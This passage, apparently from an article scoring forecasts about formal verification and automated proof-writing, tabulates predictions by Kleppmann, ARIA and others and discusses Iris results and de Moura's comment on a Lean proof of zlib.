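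| Formal verification becomes mainstream (Kleppmann) | "Foreseeable future" | Cannot be scored without a measure of "mainstream" |
| Tools can regenerate large programs from specifications (*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time*) | "A few years" from August 2026 | Open |
| ARIA's teams build verified components fit for real use (Donaldson) | None given | A funding goal, with no stated probability |

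Kleppmann's forecast of automated proof-writing has the most evidence so far. Kan and colleagues published their Iris results about seven months after he made it, so he was right early unless he meant proofs of whole systems, in which case the forecast still has a few years to come true.

De Moura, the chief architect of Lean, said of the zlib proof, "This was not expected to be possible yet." He did not say who had thought it would take longer or how unlikely they had considered it, so this apparently wrong forecast can't be scored for accuracy.
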